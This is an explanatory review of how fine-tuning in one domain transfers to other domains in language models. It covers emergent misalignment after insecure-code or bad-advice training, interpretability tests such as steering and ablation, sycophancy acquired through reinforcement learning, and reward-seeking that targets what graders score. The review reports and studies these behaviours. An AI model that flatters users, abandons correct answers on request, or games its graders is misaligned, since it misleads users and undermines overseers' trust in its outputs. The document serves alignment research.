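# Shared input features and the transfer of trained behaviour across domains in language models

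## What a shared feature is and how its effects are tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a huge body of writing, then train it further, usually on a much narrower set of examples. A model that learns a behaviour from this further training in one domain (a kind of input with its own subject or task, such as medical questions or Python coding) often shows the same behaviour in domains that the further training did not cover. Researchers call this cross-domain transfer. One possible explanation is that the model represents something that inputs from the different domains have in common, a *shared feature*, and that the further training tied the behaviour to that feature. To test this, researchers have to examine the model's internal states and change them.

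### How a chat model reads and learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, all such models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have had chat training. A chat template therefore turns a conversation into one sequence, placing marker tokens around each message to show whether it comes from the user, the assistant (the model itself) or the system. The system prompt is a message, usually at the start, that directs how the model should act.

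The wrapper around a user's question consists of the template, the system prompt and any formatting instruction. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes a single formatter that annotates every instruction-training example for Gemma models and annotates prompts the same way when people use the models. A question about a rash therefore reaches the model in the same format as a question about a pension.

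As the model processes each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. These pass between layers mainly through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads, which mostly carry information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at a single token, both write to the stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the stream at any layer as the initial encoding of the input plus everything that earlier components have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add or subtract a term and let the rest of the computation run.

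Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen prompts and answers, which makes those answers more likely. To save compute, many experiments freeze the original weights and train only a few small matrices added alongside them, called low-rank adapters. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a score, as a single number, carries much less information than a written answer.

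### Cue, feature and behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one domain can make it misaligned in others. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on harmful medical advice. When they asked the model 168 questions from outside medicine, eight times each, 26.8% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested transfer between medicine and finance directly in a larger model of the same family. Medical training increased the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to financial questions, and financial training increased that preference on medical questions by rather more.

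Three things in this example need to be kept distinct. The *cue* is a visible property of the prompt that anyone can read and edit, such as the chat template, a system prompt or the words "should I". The *behaviour* is the bad advice, which a grader can score. The *feature*, which lies between the cue and the behaviour, is a property of the input that the model represents internally. Here it might be "the speaker is a careless adviser", or merely "this is a request for advice".

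Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and causally influences how the model expresses it. In most studies that structure is a direction, and projecting the activations onto it measures how active the feature is. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. This may happen because models represent more features than they have neurons. Treating features as directions is an approximation that works for some concepts and fails for others. Even a direction that works may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept.

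A feature can track a cue closely yet have little effect on behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responds strongly to the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it, the output did not change meaningfully, and at high strength the model just repeated the word "school". Likewise, in the medical example, a feature active on every request for advice would count as shared between medicine and money, but it might not affect the quality of the advice.

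### The insecure-code experiment

In the best-known case of transfer, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that had security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This is an example of emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

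The size of the effect depends on the questions. Nadaf reports that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples for eight selected questions, and in 6% for a wider set of 48 that the team had registered in advance. The 6% figure is probably the better guide to how far the behaviour spreads, since nobody picked those questions for their striking answers.

To test whether insecure code alone was enough, Betley and colleagues built a control dataset that kept the vulnerable code but had the user request it for an educational purpose, such as a security course. Models trained on this dataset showed almost none of the broad misalignment, and Betley and colleagues concluded that the training data must carry a hidden malicious intent for the effect to appear. They also distinguished the effect from a model simply no longer refusing harmful requests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński,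 Betley and colleagues, 2026) later elicited the misalignment from models trained on the educational version, using prompts that resembled the training data.

The control does not separate the two cases in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same two datasets, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0%, which is, if anything, the reverse of the expected difference. Insecure code produced little misalignment in that model, so this does not overturn the result in GPT-4o, but it does weaken the case for treating the contrast as a general rule.

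Misalignment also spreads from training in domains other than code. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write requests and bad answers in eight such domains, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned the model on each. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, but the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice first listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

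In the original experiment, a second model, also GPT-4o, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. To count as misaligned, an answer must score under 30 for alignment and 50 or more for coherence. The coherence rule is needed because fine-tuning can damage a model's fluency, and garbled text would otherwise count as misaligned.

Other teams have kept the scheme and changed its settings. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same alignment threshold and a set of 56 questions with the same split of eight and 48. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence score of 70 and use a different judge, while Wang and colleagues use 44 questions and a stricter grader. The difference between a rate of 27% in one study and 20% in another may therefore come only from the questions and the judge, so it is more informative to compare a model with its own control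 under the same scoring.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can identify features that may cause the change in behaviour, but it can't establish that they do. For example, after the medical training a feature might become much more active on questions about money, with its activity rising and falling with the rate of bad advice. The feature may be causing the advice, but the same correlation would appear if training had increased both separately, or if the feature were only responding to harmful text the model had already begun to write.

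The same problem affects probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues explain that later layers may never use it. They add that the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Haseeb and Tahir likewise caution that the direction they computed from the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers may partly encode style or content.

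A correlation cannot show that a feature is enough to produce a behaviour (sufficiency), that the behaviour depends on the feature (necessity), or where in the model the relevant computation happens (location). Researchers have to intervene to test these.

### Steering, ablation and patching

**Steering** tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour. The researcher multiplies a direction *v* by a strength α and adds it to the activations *h* while the model runs, giving *h* + α*v*. Researchers often obtain *v* by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of text and subtracting one average from the other. If a model that never saw the bad medical data starts to give harmful advice under steering, the direction is sufficient. Steering in almost any direction makes the output incoherent if the strength is large enough, so Wang and colleagues set the strength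 for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

A successful steering experiment does not show that the fine-tuned model itself uses that direction. Steering may change several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use for that purpose. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how researchers can be misled in this way when they replace activations along a chosen direction. The direction can combine two unrelated ones, one that differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but that the model does not use when processing those inputs. The combined direction passes the test even though neither component has the role that the researcher attributes to it.

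**Ablation** tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour. The researcher removes the part of the activations that lies along the feature's direction, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the behaviour goes away. In the running example, removing the feature should make bad financial advice rarer. If it does not, the feature may still matter, because models contain backups. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes attention heads that normally do little on a task but take over when a researcher disables the main ones. In one study, they made up for about 70% of what was lost.

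Ablating a feature during training tests something different from ablating it afterwards. Nadaf removed, throughout fine-tuning, a small group of directions that reflect what kind of speaker the model is portraying (persona features). Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing the same directions after training cut misalignment by only about a third. This suggests that the misalignment needed those directions to form but depended on them much less afterwards. However, removing them during fine-tuning also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the model may have failed to learn that behaviour, rather than learning it without generalising.

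**Patching** tests which parts of a model carry a given piece of information. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves a component's activations, and pastes them into a second run. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If pasting one layer's activations from the Louvre run makes the model answer "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt, that layer carries information about the landmark. The two runs can also come from different models, such as the original and the fine-tuned one, both given the same question about money.

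Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not shows which components can restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which components it needs. The results often differ. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring either alone does nothing, but breaking either destroys it. If one of the two is enough, restoring either brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect. Testing in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

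### Controls with random directions

Even random changes to a model's activations can change what it writes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random vectors weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. In *Angular Steering* (2025), rotating activations within randomly chosen planes had little effect on five of six models but changed the behaviour of the sixth erratically. Without a control, an experimenter could mistake either effect for that of a feature.

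The remedy is to repeat the intervention with a random substitute of the same size. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for ablation by removing the same number of random directions. If performance falls just as far, there is no evidence that the model was using the property in question. *Amnesic Probing* also restores the missing information to see whether performance recovers, a check that *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also uses.

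A patching experiment by Haseeb and Tahir shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. They replaced the output of five attention heads in the medical model with the output of the same heads in the original model, and misaligned answers on nine test questions fell from 38.9% to 22.9%. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers lowered the rate to 33.5% on average, so about a third of the 16-point drop came from disturbing those layers at all. The choice of heads accounts for the other 10.6 points. Even with the chosen heads replaced, more than half of the misalignment remained.

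Researchers have to judge what makes a control ablation "the same size" as the one being tested. Nadaf's control removed an equal number of random directions and left misalignment practically unchanged, at 27.5%. But random directions usually carry less of the model's activity than meaningful ones, so the control disturbed the model less. Nadaf acknowledges that the study lacks a control matched on activity.

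### When one feature can be said to drive several behaviours

These tests were mostly designed for one behaviour at a time. The claim that a single feature is behind both the bad medical advice and the bad financial advice asks for more:

1. The feature is active on both kinds of question, and already active before the answer starts. Otherwise it may only reflect bad advice that is already on the page.
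2. Adding the direction to a model without the harmful training produces bad advice in both domains. The direction should come from one domain and face its test in the other, because two directions fitted separately may be two features under one name.
3. Removing that same direction from the trained model reduces bad advice in both domains. If only the medical advice improves, the financial advice has another source, or a backup.
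4. Both effects clearly exceed those of matched random directions, and the model remains coherent and competent at other things.
5. The medical training changed how active the feature is on financial questions, or changed what the model does when it is active. Without this, researchers have found a lever that moves both behaviours, but not the route by which training moved them.

The fourth condition has to be applied carefully to a shared feature. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score that divides an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by its total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. A feature that drives bad advice in ten domains would score poorly if one domain were the target and the other nine were the controls. The controls have to be behaviours that the feature should not affect under the hypothesis, such as arithmetic or grammar, and researchers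 need to name them before running the test.

Few results will meet all five conditions. Necessity and sufficiency are usually matters of degree, because models distribute computation over many components and often have more than one way to produce the same output. The findings also hold only for the kinds of prompt tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress for patching. A feature that passes every test on medicine and money may have no effect on how the same model handles code.

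## How training ties a behaviour to a feature that many inputs share

A model uses the same weights for every input, so training on medical questions can change its answers to questions about cooking. The size of the change depends on which features the two kinds of question share inside the model and on what else the training data contains.

### A linear example

The mechanism is easiest to see in an invented model far simpler than a language model. It describes each prompt with three features: the usual chat wrapper, a medical subject and a cooking subject. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, so a medical question in the wrapper is (1, 1, 0) and a cooking question in the wrapper is (1, 0, 1). The model has one weight for each feature and adds up the weights of the features that are present. A total of +1 means bad advice, −1 means good advice, and 0 means no leaning either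 way. All three weights start at zero.

Now train the model on one medical question with a bad answer. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a squared error, one step changes the weights **w** by

Δ**w** = η (*y* − **w**·**x**) **x**

where **x** is the prompt's list of features, *y* is the target score (here +1) and η is the size of the step. The score of any other prompt **x′** then changes by

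η (*y* − **w**·**x**) (**x**·**x′**).

The last factor, the dot product, is the number of features that the two prompts share. For the training prompt with itself, it is two. The cooking question in the same wrapper shares one feature with the training prompt, so its score moves half as far towards bad advice as the training prompt's, although the training data contained nothing about cooking. Without the wrapper, the cooking question shares no features with the training prompt, and its score does not change.

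If training continues until the error disappears, the weights converge to (½, ½, 0). Other weights would fit the medical example equally well, including (0, 1, 0), which gives the wrapper no weight, and (1, 0, 0), which gives the subject no weight. They all fit because the example has both features. Gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which weights the two features equally.

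Suppose the training data also includes a cooking question in the same wrapper, with a good answer and a target of −1. The wrapper and medical weights must still add up to 1, and the wrapper and cooking weights must add up to −1. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are 0 for the wrapper, 1 for the medical feature and −1 for the cooking feature. The wrapper's weight is 0 because the bad example pulls it up and the good one pulls it down by the same amount. The bad behaviour therefore depends on the medical feature alone, and a tax question in the same wrapper, which scored ½ before, now scores 0.

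The wrapper's weight cancels completely only because the two targets are equal and opposite. A chat model usually gives good cooking advice already, so it may be more realistic to treat the weights as changes from the original model and give the good examples a target of 0, meaning no change. The smallest solution is then (⅓, ⅔, −⅓), and the tax question still scores ⅓.

| Prompt | Bad medical example only | With a good cooking example, target −1 | With a good cooking example, target 0 |
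|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question in the wrapper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooking question in the wrapper | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| Tax question in the wrapper | ½ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Medical question without the wrapper | ½ | 1 | ⅔ |

Adding good examples from other subjects would lower the wrapper's weight further, but repeating the cooking example would not, because the model already fits it exactly. With good examples from *m* different subjects, each with a target of 0, the wrapper's weight is 1/(*m* + 2), so eight subjects bring it down to a tenth. This is one reason to mix ordinary examples in the same format into a narrow fine-tuning set, and to take them from many subjects. The good examples also strengthen the link between bad advice and medicine, as the bottom row of the table shows, so they confine the behaviour to medicine without removing it.

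### Which of two confounded features wins

Two features are confounded when they always occur together in the training data, as the wrapper and the medical subject did at first. They received equal weight because both had a value of 1. If the wrapper had a value of 3 instead, the smallest solution would be (0.3, 0.1, 0), and the wrapper would supply 0.9 of the medical question's score. In a linear model, then, each confounded feature's share of the score is proportional to the square of its value, so a feature with a much larger value than the others can supply nearly all of the score.

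Researchers have run contests of this kind in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In one, they fine-tuned the model to label Spanish passages containing code as X and English prose passages as Y. They then tested it on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English with code. The model sorted these passages by language and largely ignored whether they contained code.

The researchers repeated this with 37 features, which made 663 usable pairs. They trained on each pair in both arrangements (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for 1,326 contests in all. The result of each contest was the average log-odds, over the two unseen combinations, that the model followed feature A instead of feature B. They found that they could give each feature a single number *s*, its strength, such that

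result of A against B ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B).

Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. When the researchers left out one pair and predicted its winner from the other results, they were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases.

The strongest features included language and leetspeak (spelling that substitutes digits for letters), both of which are visible throughout a passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Harmfulness was stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model, but the ranking was broadly similar. A classifier trained on harmful passages that share a distinctive style will therefore probably learn the style.

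The linear account of why training ties behaviour to some features rather than others fits part of this evidence. The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations, which is equivalent to fitting a linear model to fixed features. In the probes, a feature's strength against competing features closely followed how far it moved the average activations over the passage. The match was looser for fine-tuned models, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but this rose to 0.85 when the researchers measured activations only at the final token, just before the model answers. Fine-tuning can change how the model gathers information from the passage, which may be why a short, exact trigger string was much stronger in fine-tuning than its effect on the average activations would suggest.

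A feature's strength can also vary with how it is paired. When the researchers trained a model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned to classify by mood. When they used confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it learned to classify by confidence. If each feature had a single fixed strength, the model would have used the same feature both times. An instruction naming the property to classify by usually moved a fine-tuned model towards that property, but barely moved a probe that averaged over the passage.

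These results come from classifiers that output one letter, and an assistant that writes whole answers may behave differently. An automated research system did much of the work, and the person directing it thought the overall account was about 80% likely to be right, with at least one of the conclusions probably wrong. The contests also differ from narrow fine-tuning in that they always had two classes, so a feature was useful only if it distinguished one from the other. When every training answer is bad, a model can reduce its error by using something present in every prompt, such as the wrapper, or by becoming more likely to give bad answers regardless of the prompt.

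### The first training step in a language model

A language model's features depend on its weights, so its behaviour is not linear like the example's, but a similar rule holds approximately for a small enough training step. Training on one prompt changes another prompt's score in proportion to the dot product of the two prompts' gradients. A prompt's gradient lists how much a small change to each weight would affect that prompt's score. Two prompts with no words in common can have overlapping gradients if the model processes them with the same weights in similar ways.

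Nadaf measured this overlap in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it. Each test question was unrelated to the training data and came with two prepared answers of similar length, one misaligned and one aligned. The margin *M* is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, so a rise in *M* means that the model has shifted towards the misaligned answer. For test question *i* and training set *D*, the first-step measurement is

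*R*₁⁽ⁱ⁾[*D*] = ⟨∇*M*ᵢ(θ_pre), *u*_D⟩, where *u*_D = −sign(∇*L*_D(θ_pre)).

Here θ_pre denotes the model's weights before fine-tuning, and *L*_D is its error on the training set *D*. The direction of the first step under Adam, a common optimiser, is *u*_D. That step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, whichever reduces the error. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is positive when the first step of training on *D* would push the model towards the misaligned answer to question *i*.

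Across 75 clusters of test prompts, the first training step on the insecure-code dataset raised the margin more than the first step on the educational version of the same code. The difference was 1.297 million nats per unit step (95% interval 0.710 to 1.877 million), and it was positive in 69% of clusters. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. The number is so large only because a "unit step" moves every trainable weight by 1, far more than any real training step does.

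The user's stated purpose slightly affects the direction of training from the start, even when the code is identical. The two datasets gave almost the same pattern across the test prompts, with a correlation of 0.99, and the difference between them was only about 7% of the effect they had in common.

That common push is harder to explain. To compare different kinds of training data, Nadaf used the cosine between the two directions, which removes the effect of their size:

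| Source of the first step | Cosine with the misalignment margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with its link to the prompts destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary benign chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

Benign chat pushed towards the misaligned answers more than insecure code did, and scrambled data pushed hardest. The complete weight changes of three models that had become misaligned after training on medical, financial or sporting advice were five to seven times less aligned with the margin than the first training step on insecure code was. If the measurement tracked how harmful a dataset is, the order should have been roughly reversed.

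Part of the explanation may be that the margin is a difference, so it rises when the misaligned answer becomes more likely or when the aligned answer becomes less likely. Nadaf notes that the aligned answer can become less likely for reasons unconnected to misalignment. A shared chat format could also contribute, as the wrapper did in the linear example, but Nadaf does not establish what the common push consists of. The measurement also uses the gradient over all the trainable weights, so it does not identify a particular feature. The persona directions Nadaf found in the same model are one candidate for what carries the small difference between insecure and educational code.

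The first step predicted later training quite well. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on each dataset and measured the margin at six checkpoints. The change in margin in each cluster of prompts correlated with the first-step measurement at 0.77 to 0.80. The slope was nearly the same at step 20 (1.57 × 10⁻⁶) as at step 375 (1.60 × 10⁻⁶), so the pattern across prompts formed early and held.

A developer can use the correlation to predict which test prompts will move, but not to tell which datasets are dangerous. Nadaf attributes most of its predictive power to the fact that some prompts have margins that shift easily under almost any training. The margin rose on average after both educational and insecure training, and when a judge scored the models' written answers, the educational versions were if anything worse. A developer who screened new datasets by the raw first-step number would have flagged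 benign chat ahead of insecure code. The number is more informative for comparing two datasets that have identical content but differ in one respect.

### Reinforcement learning and traits that nobody rewarded

When reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely, anything else those answers have in common becomes more likely too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this to animal breeding. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

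Their account starts with a *trait*, meaning any property that a researcher can score for a prompt *x* and an answer *a*. Write *s*ₜ(*x*, *a*) for the score at training step *t*. The trait level *T*ₜ is the average score over the prompts and answers that the model produces at that step:

*T*ₜ = Eₜ[*s*ₜ].

A training step makes some answers more likely and others less. Let ω be the factor by which the probability of each one changes, so that ω = 1.2 means a rise of a fifth. Because probabilities must still add up to 1, the average of ω under the old model is exactly 1. Multiplying by ω also turns an average under the old model into an average under the new one. (This requires that the new model produce no answer that was impossible before.) The change in the trait level is therefore

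Δ*T* = Eₜ₊₁[*s*ₜ₊₁] − Eₜ[*s*ₜ] = Eₜ[ω *s*ₜ₊₁] − Eₜ[*s*ₜ].

Replacing *s*ₜ₊₁ with *s*ₜ + Δ*s* gives

Δ*T* = (Eₜ[ω *s*ₜ] − Eₜ[*s*ₜ]) + Eₜ[ω Δ*s*].

The part in brackets is the covariance of ω and *s*ₜ, since the average of ω is 1. The result is

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*ₜ) + E[ω Δ*s*].

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. The first term, *selection*, is positive when training favours answers with more of the trait. The second, *transmission*, covers changes in the trait score of the same answer. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so the second term is zero for traits that a reader can judge from the text. Transmission matters for internal traits, because training may change how the model represents a concept.

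For instance, suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and these score 1 for flattery while the rest score 0. If a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of each other answer by 0.8, the covariance between score and multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and flattery rises from 50% to 60% of answers. This can happen even if the grader scores only accuracy, as long as the flattering answers happen to be more accurate.

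Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking* when the reward does not explicitly target the trait. They first demonstrated it in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's hidden quality, and they gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not spread if no answer had it at the start.

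They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and another set of runs had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave each of 512 test questions two different wrong hints and checked whether the model's answer changed to match the hint.

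Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end. The trait level calculated from the covariance differed from the measured level by less than 0.033 in every condition.

The sharp divide between 25% and 50% makes sense, because with four options a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. A weak model that copies a hint which is right half the time scores better than one that guesses, so copying itself earned reward. This raises a doubt about the name "hitchhiking", since the hitchhiking traits in the artificial system did nothing to earn reward. The experiment is perhaps better described as a model learning a shortcut that the grader could not distinguish from arithmetic.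 Either way, the result is unwelcome for a developer, because a correct reward still produced a model that abandons right answers on request.

A further experiment applied the same calculation to internal features. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school arithmetic problems for 20 steps and tracked 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate, often interpretable directions. Before training, five features had the strongest positive correlations with reward, five had the strongest negative ones, and five, the controls, had almost none. During training, the first group generally became more active and the second less active. Both levelled off after about three to five steps, although accuracy continued to improve. The controls stayed near their starting levels overall. The correlation between predicted and measured changes from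 one checkpoint to the next was 0.98.

To remove the transmission term, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features. This made the test clean but left out much of what matters for shared features, because training could not change what any feature responded to while the lower layers were frozen. It could only lead the model to write text that activated some features more than others. Ordinary training also changes the lower layers, so a direction that represented a concept before training may not represent it afterwards. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that freezing layers may be impractical in real training and that researchers may need to recalibrate their measurements during training.

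The close agreement in these experiments is less surprising because the Price equation follows from definitions, so reinforcement learning cannot violate it. The experiments tested whether a researcher can estimate its terms accurately from a limited number of samples. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened rather than forecast them, because a forecast would need a separate theory of how ω evolves.

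That missing theory matters most for transfer between domains. The equation holds for any set of prompts, including cooking questions that never appeared in training, but it does not explain why training on medicine should change ω for cooking. In the artificial system it would not, because each prompt had its own row in a table and updating one row did not change the others. The trait spread only because training eventually covered every prompt. In a language model, updates instead affect new prompts through shared weights and features, as in the linear example. The hint experiment shows that training can amplify an unrewarded trait, but its test used only new arithmetic questions with hints, so it does not show how far the trait would spread. Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as a route to emergent misalignment, but did not test for it.

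### Why varied training favours general strategies

More varied training increases unwanted generalisation if the behaviour earns a reward in every domain, although variety reduced it in the linear example when the added examples were good ones. Suppose training reinforces the same behaviour in *k* subjects, all in one wrapper. Every example adds to the wrapper's weight, while each subject's own feature gains weight only from that subject's examples. The wrapper's weight in the smallest solution is therefore *k*/(*k* + 1), so a question on a new subject scores ½ after training on one subject and 0.9 after training on nine.

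In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. They argue that discussion of these pressures has so far been mostly qualitative, and that developers need to identify the pressures behind a misaligned trait to address its cause.

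Training in varied environments (types of task, each with its own grader) can create such a pressure. For example, if 1,000 training steps all take place in one environment, training can reinforce both a trick that works only there and a strategy that works everywhere on all 1,000 steps. If the same steps are divided evenly among ten environments, training can reinforce each local trick on only about 100 steps, but can still reinforce the general strategy on all 1,000. The general strategy might be something the developer wants, such as checking one's work. It might also be *reward-seeking*, in which the model works out what the grader will score highly and does that. Reward-seeking can earn a high score in every environment that has a grader, including those where the highest-scoring answer is not what the developer intended.

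*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The hypothesis rests on a toy model that also includes how likely reasoning about reward was before training. If a strategy is very rare at the start, training has few chances to reinforce it. In the toy model, more diverse training can make up for this, so that reward-seeking still dominates by the end. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it does not is close to a straight line, so the diversity needed grows roughly as a power of the strategy's initial rarity. Large models may not follow the same law, because a toy model fixes in advance which strategies exist and how widely each one applies.

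Both the illustration and the toy model assume that a language model represents a strategy the same way in different environments. If a model represented "do what the grader wants" separately for coding, arithmetic and customer service, training in one domain would have little effect on the others, and each representation would be trained only by the steps in its own domain.

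## When models share features across domains and when they keep them apart

Training sometimes produces a single feature that represents the same thing across domains, but in several controlled experiments it has not. One might expect a shared feature because a model that represents the same thing separately in each domain has to learn and store it several times.

Languages are the cleanest test case for feature sharing. An English sentence and its Arabic translation have the same content but almost no tokens in common, so researchers can change the tokens while holding the content fixed. Comparing medical and financial text is less clean because the content and the tokens both change.

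### Superposition and accidental overlap

Two features can also affect each other without sharing any meaning. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

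Write *a*ᵢ for the activity of feature *i* and **v**ᵢ for its direction, with length 1. The activations are then the sum

**h** = *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + … + *a*ₖ**v**ₖ

and reading along the direction of feature *i* gives

**v**ᵢ·**h** = *a*ᵢ + Σ *a*ⱼ(**v**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ), summed over all the other features *j*.

The second term, interference, stays manageable partly because most features are inactive on most inputs. If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of inputs, both are active on only one input in 10,000. The space also has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles than exactly at right angles. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the number of these near-right-angle directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

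In an extreme case, a model can store two features in a single dimension by pointing them in opposite directions. A readout that sets negative values to zero recovers each feature well if the two are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues note that a linear readout would miss at least half the variance of each.

Superposition can make training transfer between prompts that share no features. In the linear example, the effect of one prompt on another depended on the number of features they shared. If the model instead learns from the activations **h**, the effect depends on **h**·**h′**, which also includes the overlaps between different features. Suppose a medical question and a tax question each activate one feature, and these two different features have directions with a cosine of 0.1. Training on the medical question then changes the model's output on the tax question a tenth as much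 as its output on the medical question. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) uses this kind of interference to explain why fine-tuning damages unrelated capabilities.

Accidental overlap is probably a weak explanation for a broad and consistent change in behaviour. The cosine between two random directions in 2,500 dimensions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude, and is as likely to be negative as positive.

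But some overlap reflects which features tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia text. Words that often appeared together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. This happened mainly when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural interference from incidental interference. The cosine between two directions is not enough to determine which kind is present.

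Overlap makes steering harder to interpret too, because steering along one direction also changes the readings of directions that overlap with it. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduced this effect in Gemma 2 2B by penalising overlap between the directions of a sparse autoencoder and then adapting the model around it. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model solved the same word problem about "Aquaman" and still got the right answer, 624. Accuracy on school mathematics did not differ significantly with the strength of the penalty. The method required retraining the model, so the experiment does not show how much overlap an ordinary model needs.

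### Components that serve many languages

Some parts of large models serve more than one language. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose that models translate by converting a sentence into language-independent features and then generating the translation from those features. To find the attention heads involved, they compared the same model when given the right source sentence and when given an unrelated one, and estimated how much each head contributed to the model's preference for the correct translation.

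The same attention heads recurred across 56 translation directions among eight languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most widely used heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56. Disabling the ten most helpful heads for each target language reduced translation quality about twice as much as disabling random heads from the same layers. It also weakened the model's preference for correct answers to single-language multiple-choice questions more than disabling random heads did. The effect on grammar judgements was smaller, so the heads are not completely general.

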